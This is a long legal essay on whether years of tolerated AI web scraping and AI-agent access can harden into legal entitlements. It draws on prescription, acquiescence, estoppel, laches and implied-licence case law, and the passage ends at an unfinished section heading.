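# When Tolerated AI Practices Become Entitlements: Prescription, Acquiescence and Reliance in Web Scraping and Agent Access

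## What it means for a tolerated practice to become an entitlement

Many practices become common before anyone with the power to allow or forbid them has made a decision. Meanwhile, people found companies, hire staff and sign contracts that depend on the practice, or just get used to its convenience. When an authority finally takes up the question, these people will resist an answer that takes the practice away. This pattern is much older than computing. In England, a path across private land can become a public right of way if people walk it openly, without asking, for long enough and the landowner does nothing.

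Developers copy enormous numbers of web pages to train AI models, and companies offer AI agents that act on other companies' websites. In most countries, both practices became common before any legislature or court had settled whether they were lawful. The question is whether that delay can give these companies a protection they did not have at the start.

Tolerating a practice means knowing of it and neither stopping nor authorising it, so a photographer who does not know that a company copied her pictures has not tolerated the copying. An entitlement is any protection that makes a practice harder to restrict, and it can be much weaker than a right. A reliance interest is what people stand to lose because they invested or planned on the assumption that a practice would stay allowed, such as what they spent on a product that a new rule would take off the market.

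### Crawlers, robots.txt and agents

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links on them to further pages. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build their indexes. AI developers use them to collect text and images, which they clean and assemble into a training set, the collection of examples from which a model learns. In *The Great Scrape*, a law review article on privacy, Solove and Hartzog (2025) use the word "scraping" for all such automated harvesting of online data. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) distinguishes crawlers that gather training data from those that fetch pages for an AI assistant and those that feed an AI search engine.

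Site owners care about the purpose of crawling because it affects what they get in return. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain on the older web, in which publishers tolerated crawlers because search engines sent them readers. Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of more than a fifth of the web, counts how many pages each platform's crawlers fetch for every visit the platform sends back. In mid-2026 the ratio was about five for Google, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and, after a steep fall, under 2,000 for Anthropic. These ratios can overstate the gap because visits that start in an app often carry no record of their origin, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells publishers tools to address the problem. Even so, the figures suggest that publishers get far fewer visits per page crawled from OpenAI and Anthropic than from Google.

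Website owners usually turn crawlers away with a text file named robots.txt. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary standards body, published it as a standard in 2022. The file sits at the top level of the site and lists crawlers by name, with the parts of the site each should avoid. Well-behaved crawlers fetch the file first and follow it, but nothing forces them to. Koster (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, only requests that crawlers honour the rules, and adds that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". According to Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, the major search engines comply, while smaller or malicious bots often do not. The file's legal effect is unsettled.

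Chowdhury notes that robots.txt lets a site owner allow or disallow a named crawler on a given path, and do little else. The owner cannot state a price, accept indexing while refusing training, or check that a crawler's name is genuine. More than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classifies come from crawlers that serve several purposes, including Google's, so a site that refuses training may also drop out of search. An owner who does not object may therefore be content, or may have no way to object without more harm than the site can bear.

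Many owners have objected to AI crawlers. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost none to covering more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that many news publishers also blocked these crawlers. Toleration therefore describes owners as a group better in the years before 2023 than in the years since.

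An AI agent acts on a website for a particular person. OpenAI opened its agent, Dots, to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December 2026. Dots can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user opens to it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. That may well involve working inside the customer's own account, and Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

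The user has agreed to all this, but the shop may not have. In September 2026 Amazon cut off Muse, Meta's rival assistant, under Amazon's Conditions of Use. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that a robots.txt file would not have helped because Muse had no crawler name for Amazon to list. Some blocks are accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that security systems sometimes mistake agents for scrapers. A block of that kind does not express the site owner's view of agents.

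### Silence, permission and authorisation

Tolerating a practice means staying silent about it, which is easy to confuse with permitting it. For example, under Koster's standard, no rules apply to a crawler that visits a site without a robots.txt file, but the site's owner has not agreed to anything and may never have heard of the file.

Reddit was in a different position when it offered outsiders a free programming interface for collecting its data. It gave revocable permission, which is express but can be withdrawn. In 2023 Reddit ended the free access and began to charge, as Solove and Hartzog recount. Authorisation, by contrast, binds the one who gives it. The Associated Press and Axel Springer, the owner of Politico, both signed agreements in 2023 that gave OpenAI access to their material, and a publisher under such a contract cannot ordinarily withdraw access at will.

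Companies and publishers disagree about which of these situations they are in. In October 2026, Meta postponed new business terms until 20 November. Publishers say the terms let Meta scrape their sites, and *Meta delays its website-crawling terms after a publisher backlash* (Dina, 2026) reports that US publishers had demanded their withdrawal the day before the postponement. On the publishers' reading, anyone who accepted the terms would have given written permission where before they had only stayed silent.

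### Who tolerates, and under which law

It also matters who tolerates the practice. Owners of works and websites can object to what others do with their property, and if they don't, they risk at most their own claims. A regulator, such as a data protection authority or the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tolerates a practice by not applying a rule that it could apply. A legislature does so by passing no statute. Courts can decide only the cases brought to them, but they too can leave a practice's legal status unsettled for years. When Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

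One party's silence about a practice does not commit the others affected by it. A newspaper that never objects to crawlers, for example, does not settle whether crawling respects the privacy of the people named in its articles.

A single act of scraping can fall under several laws at once, and each of them can leave it unsettled in its own way. Solove and Hartzog go through the American ones:

- **Computer access.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In the 2000s courts readily found that scrapers broke it. By the late 2010s they mostly sided with the scrapers.
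- **Trespass.** In 2000 a court ordered a company named Bidder's Edge to stop scraping eBay, on the theory that its bots interfered with eBay's servers. Later courts wanted proof of harm.
- **Contract.** Some courts have held scrapers to a site's terms of service, but whether such terms amount to a contract is often unclear.
- **Copyright.** Much scraped material has an owner, but the doctrine of fair use permits some copying without a licence, and generative AI has reopened the question of how much.
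- **Privacy.** Scraping personal data conflicts, on their account, with nearly every principle that privacy laws share, including consent, limits on purpose and limits on how much data a company may collect. Litigants seldom raised the point, and regulators mostly stayed away.

So a scraper can win under one law and still face claims under others. hiQ Labs, an analytics company, collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit held that this probably did not breach the anti-hacking statute. Chang and He note that the same court suggested victims of scraping might still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass. The court dealt briefly with the interests of LinkedIn's half a billion members, which Solove and Hartzog find typical. Individuals rarely take part in the lawsuits or licensing deals, and most have no idea who has scraped them, so by the definition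 above they have not tolerated the scraping.

Europe has a stricter privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, but a similar gap between rule and practice. The Dutch data protection authority has held that scraping personal information almost always violates the regulation, yet scraping continues. European regulators have acted in stark cases. In 2022 the French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview AI €20 million after it scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system.

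### What toleration can turn into

The strongest protection is a full right, such as a right of way. Its holder may continue the practice even if the owner now objects, and can ask a court to order the removal of a fence that blocks the way. A defence is much weaker because it only defeats a lawsuit. In Amazon's case, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the user, rather than Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the anti-hacking statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says this may give AI developers a measure of protection. The ruling does not oblige Amazon to let anybody's agent in, and Amazon shut out Muse the month after it.

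Two further protections apply against governments. A regulator may have a duty to weigh reliance interests before it changes course, but it can still impose the restriction if it has properly considered what people will lose. Or the people who lose may be able to claim compensation from the state, though the restriction stays in place.

Suppose an agency bars the sale of models trained on scraped pages, and a company has spent a billion dollars on one. If the agency had a duty to weigh reliance, the company can ask a court whether the agency took that spending into account. If the company has a compensation claim, the treasury may owe it part of that money. If it has only a defence against copyright suits, that defence does not protect it from the agency's ban.

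A practice can also be fairly safe with none of these, because restricting it would be politically too difficult. Solove and Hartzog think the FTC could find scraping unfair and order companies to delete the models built with it, but almost certainly will not. The agency has been cautious since Congress disciplined it for regulating advertising to children in the 1970s, and such an order might affect most AI models in use.

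In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, saying there appeared to be no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train it. It let the service back before the end of April, in return for OpenAI giving people a way to remove their data and checking users' ages. Solove and Hartzog call this a capitulation, though one could also say the authority used the ban to win some concessions. On either reading, the ban proved hard to keep up, but OpenAI acquired no right to operate in Italy.

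Sites that block agents face a commercial version of the same pressure. According to Neely's (2026) summary in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, Meta replied to the blocks on Muse that a business that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. This appeal to dependence can work without any legal entitlement.

It is sometimes welcome when a tolerated practice becomes an entitlement. Search engines also began indexing the web without asking, and many site owners came to want it because it is how readers find them. Tori Noble, arguing against new limits on crawling in Techdirt in June 2026, says that journalists, security researchers, the Internet Archive and shoppers who use price-comparison tools depend on it too. Solove and Hartzog object to scraping but reject a total ban, partly because it would favour the large platforms that already hold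 the data. People who run small archives built on decades of open crawling also have a reliance interest, which they can lose by accident. Chowdhury reports that Longpre and colleagues warned in their audit that publishers who react against commercial training crawlers end up blocking archives and researchers as well.

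## Prescription: how long use becomes a right

Prescription is the doctrine by which toleration can produce a full right, acquired through long, open use without permission. It developed around land, but a company would be making a prescriptive claim if it said it had a right to go on scraping because it had scraped for years and nobody had stopped it. The conditions that judges set for walkers and squatters are worth reviewing before anyone applies them to a crawler.

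### Taking by use

Roman law let people become owners through long possession, which Roman lawyers called *usucapio*, a taking by use. Lord Hoffmann traced its history in the House of Lords' *Regina v Oxfordshire County Council and Another, Ex parte Sunningwell Parish Council* (1999), a case about a village field. Under the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest legal code, anyone who held a movable thing for one year, or land for two, became its owner. The holder had to have taken it in good faith, and nobody could acquire stolen or sacred things this way. The previous owner's acts and omissions did not matter. The emperor Justinian lengthened the periods, and legal systems descended from Rome's still let people become owners through long possession.

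English judges presumed that use which had lasted long enough had begun lawfully, in theory with a grant made before 1189, the year Richard I came to the throne. Nobody could prove this, so judges told juries to infer it from use within living memory, and later from twenty years' use. A claim could still fail if the right was plainly younger than 1189. One rector lost a customary fee of 13 shillings for performing weddings because, given inflation, nobody could have charged that much under Richard I. For private rights of way, judges avoided this problem with another fiction, that a more recent grant had been made in a deed since lost. Chief Justice Cockburn complained in 1867 that juries had to find that this deed had existed although nobody in court had "the shadow of a belief" in it.

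Since the grant was a fiction, attention moved to the quality of the twenty years' use. It had to be *nec vi, nec clam, nec precario*, that is, without force, secrecy or the owner's permission. Lawyers call such use "as of right", meaning as if there were a right. Hoffmann explained the three exclusions by saying that nobody could reasonably expect the owner to resist in those cases. The user's beliefs are irrelevant, so English law dropped the Roman requirement of good faith. A walker who knows the path is private can still acquire a right to use it.

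In American law, adverse possession gives an occupier ownership of the land, while a prescriptive easement gives only a right to use it in a particular way, such as driving across it. For adverse possession, the occupation must be actual, open, exclusive, hostile and continuous for a period that each state sets. In most states, "hostile" means that the occupier has no permission, and it does not require ill will. Someone claiming an easement usually does not have to show exclusive use, since two households can share a driveway. The period is five years in California and ten in New York.

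### Why long use should count

None of this is obviously fair. Someone uses what belongs to another person, and the longer it goes on the better their position becomes.

One defence of prescription is that it provides certainty. Witnesses die and documents disappear, and the buyer of a house needs to know that the track to its door will stay open. Another is that owners who have failed to enforce a right for decades have little ground to complain if the courts stop enforcing it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, was not much persuaded by either. In *The Path of the Law* (1897) he called the loss of evidence a secondary matter and asked why peace should be more desirable after twenty years than before. He justified prescription by people's attachment to what they have long used as their own, which "takes root in your being" and which they will resent losing however they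 came by it. David Hume had reached a similar view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He argued that time produces nothing real in an object, so property that arises from the passage of time must be "the offspring of the sentiments".

Some of these reasons fit scraping better than others. Server logs last better than memories of a footpath, so the concern about lost evidence is weaker. The many publishers who began blocking AI crawlers in 2023 were not neglecting their rights. Attachment fits well, because companies and their customers do come to treat a long-standing practice as theirs. That explains why they will fight a restriction, but it is only weak support for the claim that the owner deserves to lose.

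The standing objection to prescription is that it rewards trespass. In a dispute between neighbours, Justice Cory of the Ontario Court of Appeal warned that a court that finds such rights too readily may "punish the kind and thoughtful and reward the aggressor". Lord Walker approved the passage in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council* (2010). Everyone else suffers too, because owners who fear losing their land will put up fences they would not otherwise have built. Lord Hoffmann took that worry seriously, but replied that if judges carried it too far there would be no prescription left. Parliament had decided that old footpaths and open spaces were worth keeping, even where they existed because of an owner's good nature.

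### Silence and permission on the village green

Most of these cases depend on whether the owner stayed silent or gave permission, a distinction English judges have developed most fully in disputes over village greens. Under statutes of 1965 and 2006, land can become a green if local people have used it as of right for sports and pastimes for twenty years. Registration stops development, so residents tend to apply for it once a builder has appeared.

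Villagers in Sunningwell, Oxfordshire, walked dogs, flew kites and tobogganed on a ten-acre field beside the church. The field belonged first to the rector and then to a diocesan board, which got planning permission for two houses there in 1994. When the parish council applied to register the field, the board argued that successive rectors had merely been good neighbours. The House of Lords ruled for the villagers, holding that this neighbourliness made no difference because the rectors had known of the use and let it continue.

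Four years later, in *Regina v. City of Sunderland ex parte Beresford* (2003), the House of Lords considered the Sports Arena, a grassy open space in Washington, north-east England. Its public owners had mown the grass and put up benches. The city council argued that this amounted to permission, and lost. Lord Bingham accepted that an owner can give permission without words, for instance by closing the land on occasional days, but doing nothing is not enough. Lord Rodger pointed out that *precario* comes from the Roman *precarium*, a grant that the giver could revoke at will, and that such a grant takes a positive act. Encouragement did not help the council either, because an owner who encourages a use has, if anything, acquiesced in it more plainly.

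Long use can give a trespasser a right, but generally not an invited guest. Lord Walker noted the odd result that an owner whose sign reads "Private Land - Keep Out", and whom everybody ignores, may be worse off than one whose sign welcomes the public but says the welcome may end at any time. Under California's Civil Code, no length of use creates a prescriptive easement if the owner posts notices that people pass by permission and subject to the owner's control.

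In the Redcar case, people walked their dogs over a seaside golf course and waited while the golfers played their shots. The barrister who held a public inquiry for the council thought that giving way showed they were not claiming a right. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because they still crossed the fairways in large numbers, year after year, and a reasonable owner would have seen their giving way as ordinary courtesy. Such an owner must either warn them off or eventually find that they have a right. Lord Rodger agreed reluctantly, since the "green" was really part of a golf course.

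In *R (on the application of Barkas) v North Yorkshire County Council* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered a field in Whitby that the local council had laid out as a recreation ground under a housing statute. People had used it freely for at least fifty years, but their claim failed because the statute entitled them to be there. They therefore used the field "by right", and the period of use needed to acquire a right never began. The judges added that nobody should rely any longer on the decision about the Sports Arena because, on a fuller view of the facts, its public owners had also lawfully set that land aside for recreation.

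Lord Neuberger kept the distinction between silence and permission. Following the leading textbook, he said that permission requires some positive act by the owner, while passive toleration is enough for acquiescence. He rejected a suggestion by Lord Scott, one of the judges in the earlier case, that people might use land with permission and still be using it as of right. He also pointed out that toleration does not make a trespass lawful in the meantime. The owner can still sue in the nineteenth year, and the walkers have no defence.

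### Time and the state

Redcar's council lost through silence much as a private owner would, but the state itself has usually been protected. Under the old maxim *nullum tempus occurrit regi*, time does not run against the king. American courts applied the rule to their own governments, and nobody can acquire federal land by adverse possession. Justice Joseph Story gave the usual modern reason in *United States v. Hoar* (1821), which is that the public should not lose its rights and property through the negligence of its officers.

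Legislators created most of the exceptions. Since 1769, Parliament has limited the time the Crown has to reclaim land, at first to sixty years and now, for most land, to thirty. In the United States, the Color of Title Act of 1928 lets someone buy up to 160 acres of public land after holding it in good faith for more than twenty years and improving or farming it. Some states allow adverse possession of land that a town holds as an ordinary owner and has not put to public use. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. An agency that ignored a violation in 2019 may therefore be too late to fine anyone for it, but the delay does not protect a violation committed this week.

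### A crawler on a news site since 2019

Suppose a company's crawler has copied every article on a newspaper's website since 2019, and in late 2026 the newspaper goes to court to stop it. The company argues that seven years of use has given it a right to continue. In England, that is thirteen years short of the twenty required for an easement by prescription. In California, seven years would be long enough for an easement, so a court there could not reject the claim on length of use alone.

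To create a prescriptive right, the use must be open. A crawler identified by its true name meets this requirement, because the name appears in the site's logs, where a reasonable owner would see it. A crawler disguised as an ordinary browser fails because its use is secret. The harder case is a correctly identified crawler with an undisclosed purpose, because logs record the visit but not how the copy is used. In 2019 few newspapers would have guessed that their articles were going into training sets. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, only in August 2023. A court that took openness seriously might well start the prescriptive period when a reasonable publisher could have known about the training.

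The owner must also have been able to object, as the UK Supreme Court repeated in the Whitby case. The principle comes from *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), in which a confectioner's machinery had been noisy for more than twenty years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the wall. Because the doctor had no ground for complaint until then, the confectioner had acquired no right to make the noise. A publisher that cannot refuse training without dropping out of search differs somewhat from the doctor because it could at least have sued, but its silence is still poor evidence that it was content.

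In the Redcar case, Lord Rodger explained that the legal idea of force, in Roman law and in English, includes doing what the owner has told you not to do. A crawler that ignores robots.txt might therefore be using force, even though it breaks nothing and the file only requests that it stay away. In the Court of Appeal's *Winterburn & Anor v Bennett & Anor* (2016), signs were enough to defeat a claimed right. Customers and suppliers of a fish and chip shop had habitually parked in a neighbouring club's car park despite signs reserving it for the club's patrons, and the shop's owners claimed a right to the spaces and lost. Lord Justice David Richards called a sign "a peaceful and inexpensive means" of objecting, and saw no reason why people who ignore one should gain rights by doing so. As the New Law Journal's *Easement* (2016) reported, the owner did not have to be ready to back the objection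 with a barrier or a lawsuit.

By that reasoning, a line in robots.txt that tells a crawler to keep out makes every later visit forcible in the legal sense, even though the line, like a sign on a wall, only makes a request. The wording matters, though. Redcar's golf club put up signs saying that it was dangerous to trespass on the course, and a judge found them too ambiguous to have any effect. At an earlier stage of the car park dispute, Judge Purle (2015), in *Bennett v Winterburn*, held that the notices had prevented a right to park but not a right to walk across, because they dealt only with parking. A robots.txt line that names one crawler would presumably do nothing about another, and a refusal of indexing might not cover training. American owners generally have to do more, because in many states a protest alone does not stop time from running, and the owner must interrupt the use or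 sue. The nearest equivalent for a website would be to block the crawler at the server.

Permission would also defeat the company's claim. If the newspaper's robots.txt file expressly allows the crawler, or the newspaper has signed a licence, the crawler has permission and no length of use will create a right. In a 1903 case, the occupiers of a property had crossed the yard of the neighbouring inn for well over forty years, paying the innkeeper 15 shillings a year. Their claim failed because the payments looked like a series of yearly permissions. A newspaper with no robots.txt file has merely been silent, and this is the only one of these positions in which long use could become a right.

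However, anyone who puts a page on the open web invites the world to read it, so a crawler may be there by right, like the dog walkers of Whitby, as far as that invitation extends. Whether it extends to copying for training is a question about implied licences. The same difficulty is clearer with AI agents. An agent that signs in to a customer's account either has the shop's permission, in which case time does not run, or is defying the shop's terms, in which case its use counts as forcible.

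The company would have little trouble proving continuous use if its crawler returned every day. A single bulk download in 2019 would probably not be enough, since English judges once rejected a claim to a track that people had used for carting timber felled on a fifteen-year rotation.

The claim also fails because the company has not held or used any fixed thing. A footpath is the same strip of ground for twenty years, whereas a news site is a growing collection of separate works, including articles published after the copying began in 2019. The newspaper keeps every article the crawler copies, so the company has not possessed anything to the newspaper's exclusion. An easement in English law must also benefit some neighbouring land, and the company has none. Each copy is a new act, and in American copyright law each new infringement starts its own limitation period, so a newspaper that said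 nothing until 2039 could still object to the next copy.

Japan comes closest to an exception. Its Civil Code allows people to acquire property rights other than ownership by exercising them for a long time. In a 1997 case about Popeye neckties, the Supreme Court accepted that the right to reproduce a work could in principle be one of these rights. But the claimant must have exercised the right exclusively, as the copyright owner would. A company whose crawler was one of dozens copying the same newspaper could not show that it had done so.

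Even a successful claim against the newspaper would not affect other people's rights. In *Bakewell Management v Brandwood* (2004), the House of Lords held that years of driving could create an easement even though the driving had been a criminal offence, because the landowner could have made it lawful by consenting. That reasoning does not cover uses that the owner's consent could not have made lawful, and a newspaper cannot waive the data protection rights of the people named in its articles.

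### What a regulator can take from land law

Prescription therefore gives nobody a right to scrape. A regulator can still learn from it how an owner's silence can turn tolerated use into a right, without accepting the doctrine.

A landowner who expressly permits a use, and can withdraw that permission, keeps the power to refuse it later, while long silence puts that power at risk. An official who is unsure about a practice may feel the opposite, that silence keeps every option open and any form of approval gives something away. Objecting also takes little effort, provided that the notice names the use and people can see it.

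In the Redcar case, Lord Hope stressed that an owner who has acquiesced in certain acts loses the power to stop those acts but can still stop more intrusive versions of them. Someone who acquires a right of way on foot, for example, cannot drive a lorry along the path. Similarly, publishers who tolerated search indexing from the 1990s onwards did not thereby accept copying for AI training, even if the crawlers look alike in the logs. A regulator could apply this principle by recording which uses it tolerates and at what scale.

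The analogy is weaker when the silent party is a regulator. A rector who lets villagers use his field is risking his own property, while a regulator's power exists for the benefit of other people, many of whom have never heard of the practice. The judges in the Whitby case expected a private owner to protect his rights, but thought it wrong to read much into the silence of a council that had set the land aside for the public. Regulators are not in quite the same position as that council, but the case suggests caution about treating official inaction as a surrender.

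Land law also sets a definite period. Redcar's council could have worked out when twenty years of use would be complete, but a company that watches a regulator do nothing has no fixed period to count. Each year of inaction makes it a little more plausible that the practice is settled, though nobody can point to the day it became so. England has changed how the period works for squatters' claims. In *J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd v Graham* (2002), the House of Lords applied the old rules and let a farming family keep 23 hectares of development land that they had gone on grazing after the owner refused to renew their agreement. The Land Registration Act 2002 has since stopped owners of most registered land from losing it this way without notice. A squatter must now apply for title after ten years. The Land Registry then writes to the owner, who usually has two years to recover the land after objecting.

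## Acquiescence: when an owner's silence counts as consent

The villagers of Sunningwell needed twenty years of use, tolerated by the rector, to acquire a right. Acquiescence is silence that a court later treats as consent because people would have expected an objection. It usually has no fixed period, and a few years can be enough if the silent party knew what was happening and had good reason to complain. A company with no prescriptive right to crawl a news site might therefore still argue that the newspaper had consented by not objecting.

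Two related doctrines, estoppel and laches, arise in the same lawsuits as acquiescence. Estoppel stops a party from going back on words or conduct that another has reasonably relied on to their detriment. Laches bars a claim when the claimant's unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. Suppose a newspaper finds out in 2023 that an AI company is copying its archive. If the newspaper keeps quiet while every comparable paper complains, the company may argue that the newspaper acquiesced. If the newspaper's chief executive tells the company that the paper will never sue, and the company then spends $10 million on a product built around the archive, the company can plead estoppel. If the newspaper says nothing and sues in 2035, after the engineers who did the copying have left and the logs are gone, laches is the natural defence, even if nobody thought the paper had agreed.

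The doctrines also differ in how much they protect. Estoppel helps only the party who relied, so a rival AI company gains nothing from the chief executive's promise. Under laches, the owner loses a remedy but keeps the right. Acquiescence comes closest to actual permission, and between states it can permanently settle a border.

Nineteenth-century English judges also asked what the person using the property had believed. In *Ramsden v Dyson* (1866), Lord Cranworth said that if an owner sees a stranger building on his land and realizes the stranger mistakenly thinks he owns it, the owner cannot stay silent and then claim the building. But if the stranger knows whose land it is, the owner may stay silent and still claim the building. An AI company that copies a newspaper knows that it does not own the articles. It may be mistaken about whether the law allows the copying, but the newspaper is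 often no better informed. Later judges relaxed Cranworth's test, though a defendant who knew of the owner's right still has a weaker case.

### Silence between states

Acquiescence matters a great deal between states, which have no legislature above them to set a limitation period. In the *Fisheries* case (1951), Britain asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, to reject Norway's fishing limits. Norway measured its four-mile zone from straight lines joining the outermost rocks and islands of its coast, which closed waters that British trawlers wanted to fish. Norway had used this method in a decree of 1869, but Britain didn't formally protest until 1933. The court upheld the lines largely because they suited such a broken coast, and added that Britain's "prolonged abstention" would in any case have let Norway enforce them against it. Britain said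 it had not known of the Norwegian system, but the court answered that a sea power with fishing interests in the area could not have missed the decree, since France had asked Norway to explain it.

In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), Thailand lost a temple because it had not objected to a map. A treaty of 1904 put the border between Siam, as Thailand then was, and French-ruled Cambodia along the watershed. French officers surveyed the area and drew a map that placed the temple in Cambodia, although Thailand later argued that the watershed put it on the Siamese side. France gave the Siamese government fifty sets of the maps, and its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more. In 1930 the prince visited the temple and let a French official receive him there under the French flag. The court held by nine votes to three that these circumstances called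 for a reaction and that Siam's failure to react amounted to acceptance. It also relied on something close to estoppel, reasoning that Thailand had enjoyed a stable border for fifty years and could not now deny the map that came with it.

Canada tried a similar argument against the United States in the *Gulf of Maine* case (1984) and failed. From 1964 it had issued oil and gas exploration permits for Georges Bank, a fishing ground between the two countries, up to a line halfway between their coasts. The United States did not protest formally until 1969, and in 1965 an official of its Bureau of Land Management wrote a letter that seemed to accept the halfway line. The five judges called the American silence somewhat imprudent, but they thought a few years was too short to bind a country, and the official had no authority to settle a border. They distinguished acquiescence, which they described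 as "tacit recognition manifested by unilateral conduct", from estoppel, which they tied to preclusion, but traced both to good faith.

A state can avoid acquiescence by protesting, and a diplomatic note is usually enough. A state that objects from the start, and keeps objecting, can even be exempt from a customary rule that binds other states. In the *Fisheries* case, Britain argued that a rule limited closing lines across bays to ten miles. The court doubted that the rule existed, and said it could not bind Norway in any event because Norway had always opposed it.

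Publishers who block AI crawlers or write to AI companies are objecting much as Norway did. Amazon did not acquiesce to Perplexity's shopping agent, because it told Perplexity to keep the agent out and then sued. But Norway's objections protected only Norway, and similarly a newspaper's refusal does not protect a blogger who has not refused. The question of authority also arises here, because when a web designer leaves a default setting unchanged, it is doubtful that anyone with the power to license the firm's archive has made a decision.

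### Owners who wait to sue

Under EU trade mark law, an owner who knowingly tolerates the use of a later registered mark for five years in a row can no longer have it cancelled or stop its use, unless the later mark was registered in bad faith. As in land law, the owner must have been able to object. The American brewer Anheuser-Busch and the Czech brewer Budvar had both sold beer in Britain as Budweiser since the 1970s, and both names went on the British register on 19 May 2000. Anheuser-Busch applied to cancel Budvar's registration on 18 May 2005, one day before the five years were up. The EU Court of Justice held in 2011 that the period could not begin before the later mark was registered, so the application was in time. Anheuser-Busch still lost, because the two firms had honestly used the name side by side for so long that British drinkers knew the beers were different.

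A letter of complaint does not necessarily stop the five years from running. In a 2022 dispute between two German firms, Heitec and Heitech, the same court held that an owner whose warning letter fails must follow it up with serious steps towards a binding solution. Under such a rule, a publisher that wrote one stern letter to an AI company in 2023 and then did nothing would risk losing its right to object. Copyright has no such rule, so the example shows only what a legislature could enact.

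The US Supreme Court has largely protected copyright owners who delay suing. Paula Petrella inherited the rights to a 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta, and she said MGM had based the film *Raging Bull* on it. Her lawyer told MGM about her claim in 1998, but she did not sue until 2009. The lower courts dismissed the case for laches, or unreasonable delay. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. The Court held that because Congress had given owners three years to sue over each infringement, judges could not use laches to shorten that period for damages. Petrella could therefore claim only for what MGM had done since January 2006.

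Justice Ginsburg saw nothing wrong with an owner waiting to see whether a use hurts the original work or even helps it. Requiring owners to sue at once over every small infringement would burden the courts needlessly. On that reasoning, a publisher did nothing improper if it watched AI companies for some years to see whether chatbots would send it readers or take them away. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that an owner could wait until the defendant had spent the money and made the work profitable, and that witnesses might have died by then.

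The ruling still leaves some room for reliance. An owner who deliberately misleads a defendant into believing it won't sue can lose the whole claim through estoppel. In extraordinary cases, delay can also limit what a judge orders. Ginsburg's example was an architect who knew that builders were using copied plans and waited until people had moved into the houses. The architect could claim money, but the court would not order the houses demolished. Judges may also weigh delay when deciding whether to grant an injunction and how much profit the defendant must hand over. If a publisher knew that an AI company was training and selling a model and did not sue, the company could cite that delay to oppose an order to destroy the model, though it would still owe damages for any infringement.

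### Implied licences and the missing tag

The nearest thing to acquiescence in copyright is the implied licence, in which a court infers permission to use a work from the owner's conduct. Pomerantz explains in *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI*, a 2025 column in the Harvard Business Law Review, that American courts traditionally asked whether someone had requested the work, whether the creator had made and delivered it, and whether the creator had intended that person to copy and distribute it. The leading case concerned special effects commissioned for a horror film. Nobody commissions the web pages that a crawler copies, so judges have increasingly asked whether the conduct of both sides together shows an intention to permit the use. The Supreme Court had used similar language in a 1927 patent case, where it was enough that the other party could "properly infer" consent.

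*Field v. Google* (2006) is the case that AI companies would most like to extend. Blake Field published his writing on his own website and sued Google for letting readers open stored ("cached") copies of it from the search results. Field knew that a "no-archive" tag in the page's code would have prevented this, but he left it out. The Nevada court held that Google had reasonably read the missing tag as permission, since the tag was a well-known industry standard and Google could hardly write to the owner of every site on the web. The court also accepted an estoppel defence, because Google would have removed the copies if Field had asked. But the facts were unusually good for Google, as the judge found that Field had put the works online in order to manufacture a lawsuit.

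Two years later, in *Parker v. Yahoo!*, a Pennsylvania court followed *Field*. Parker had published his books online free of charge, knew that a robots.txt file would keep them out of the search engines' caches, and did not use one. The court found an implied licence. It also recognised that an owner who has received nothing for such a licence may revoke it, and that filing the lawsuit could revoke it. Yahoo and Microsoft might therefore be liable for copies they continued to show after he sued.

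Other courts have declined to extend the idea. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, sold its customers excerpts from Associated Press stories and argued that the agency had given permission by failing to block its crawlers. In 2013 a New York court rejected that argument because it wanted some sign that both sides intended a licence, and thought it unfair to make every copyright owner put up technical barriers when the copier could ask for permission. Meltwater also reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions, so it could hardly treat the absence of those instructions as consent.

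In *MidlevelU v. ACI* (2021), a company had republished blog articles taken from an RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest posts that software can follow. The federal appeals court for the south-eastern states accepted that letting crawlers index a site might imply permission for search engines. But the judges held that this permission did not extend to a third party's republication, just as permission to enter by the front door does not extend to a back window.

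### Could silence license AI training?

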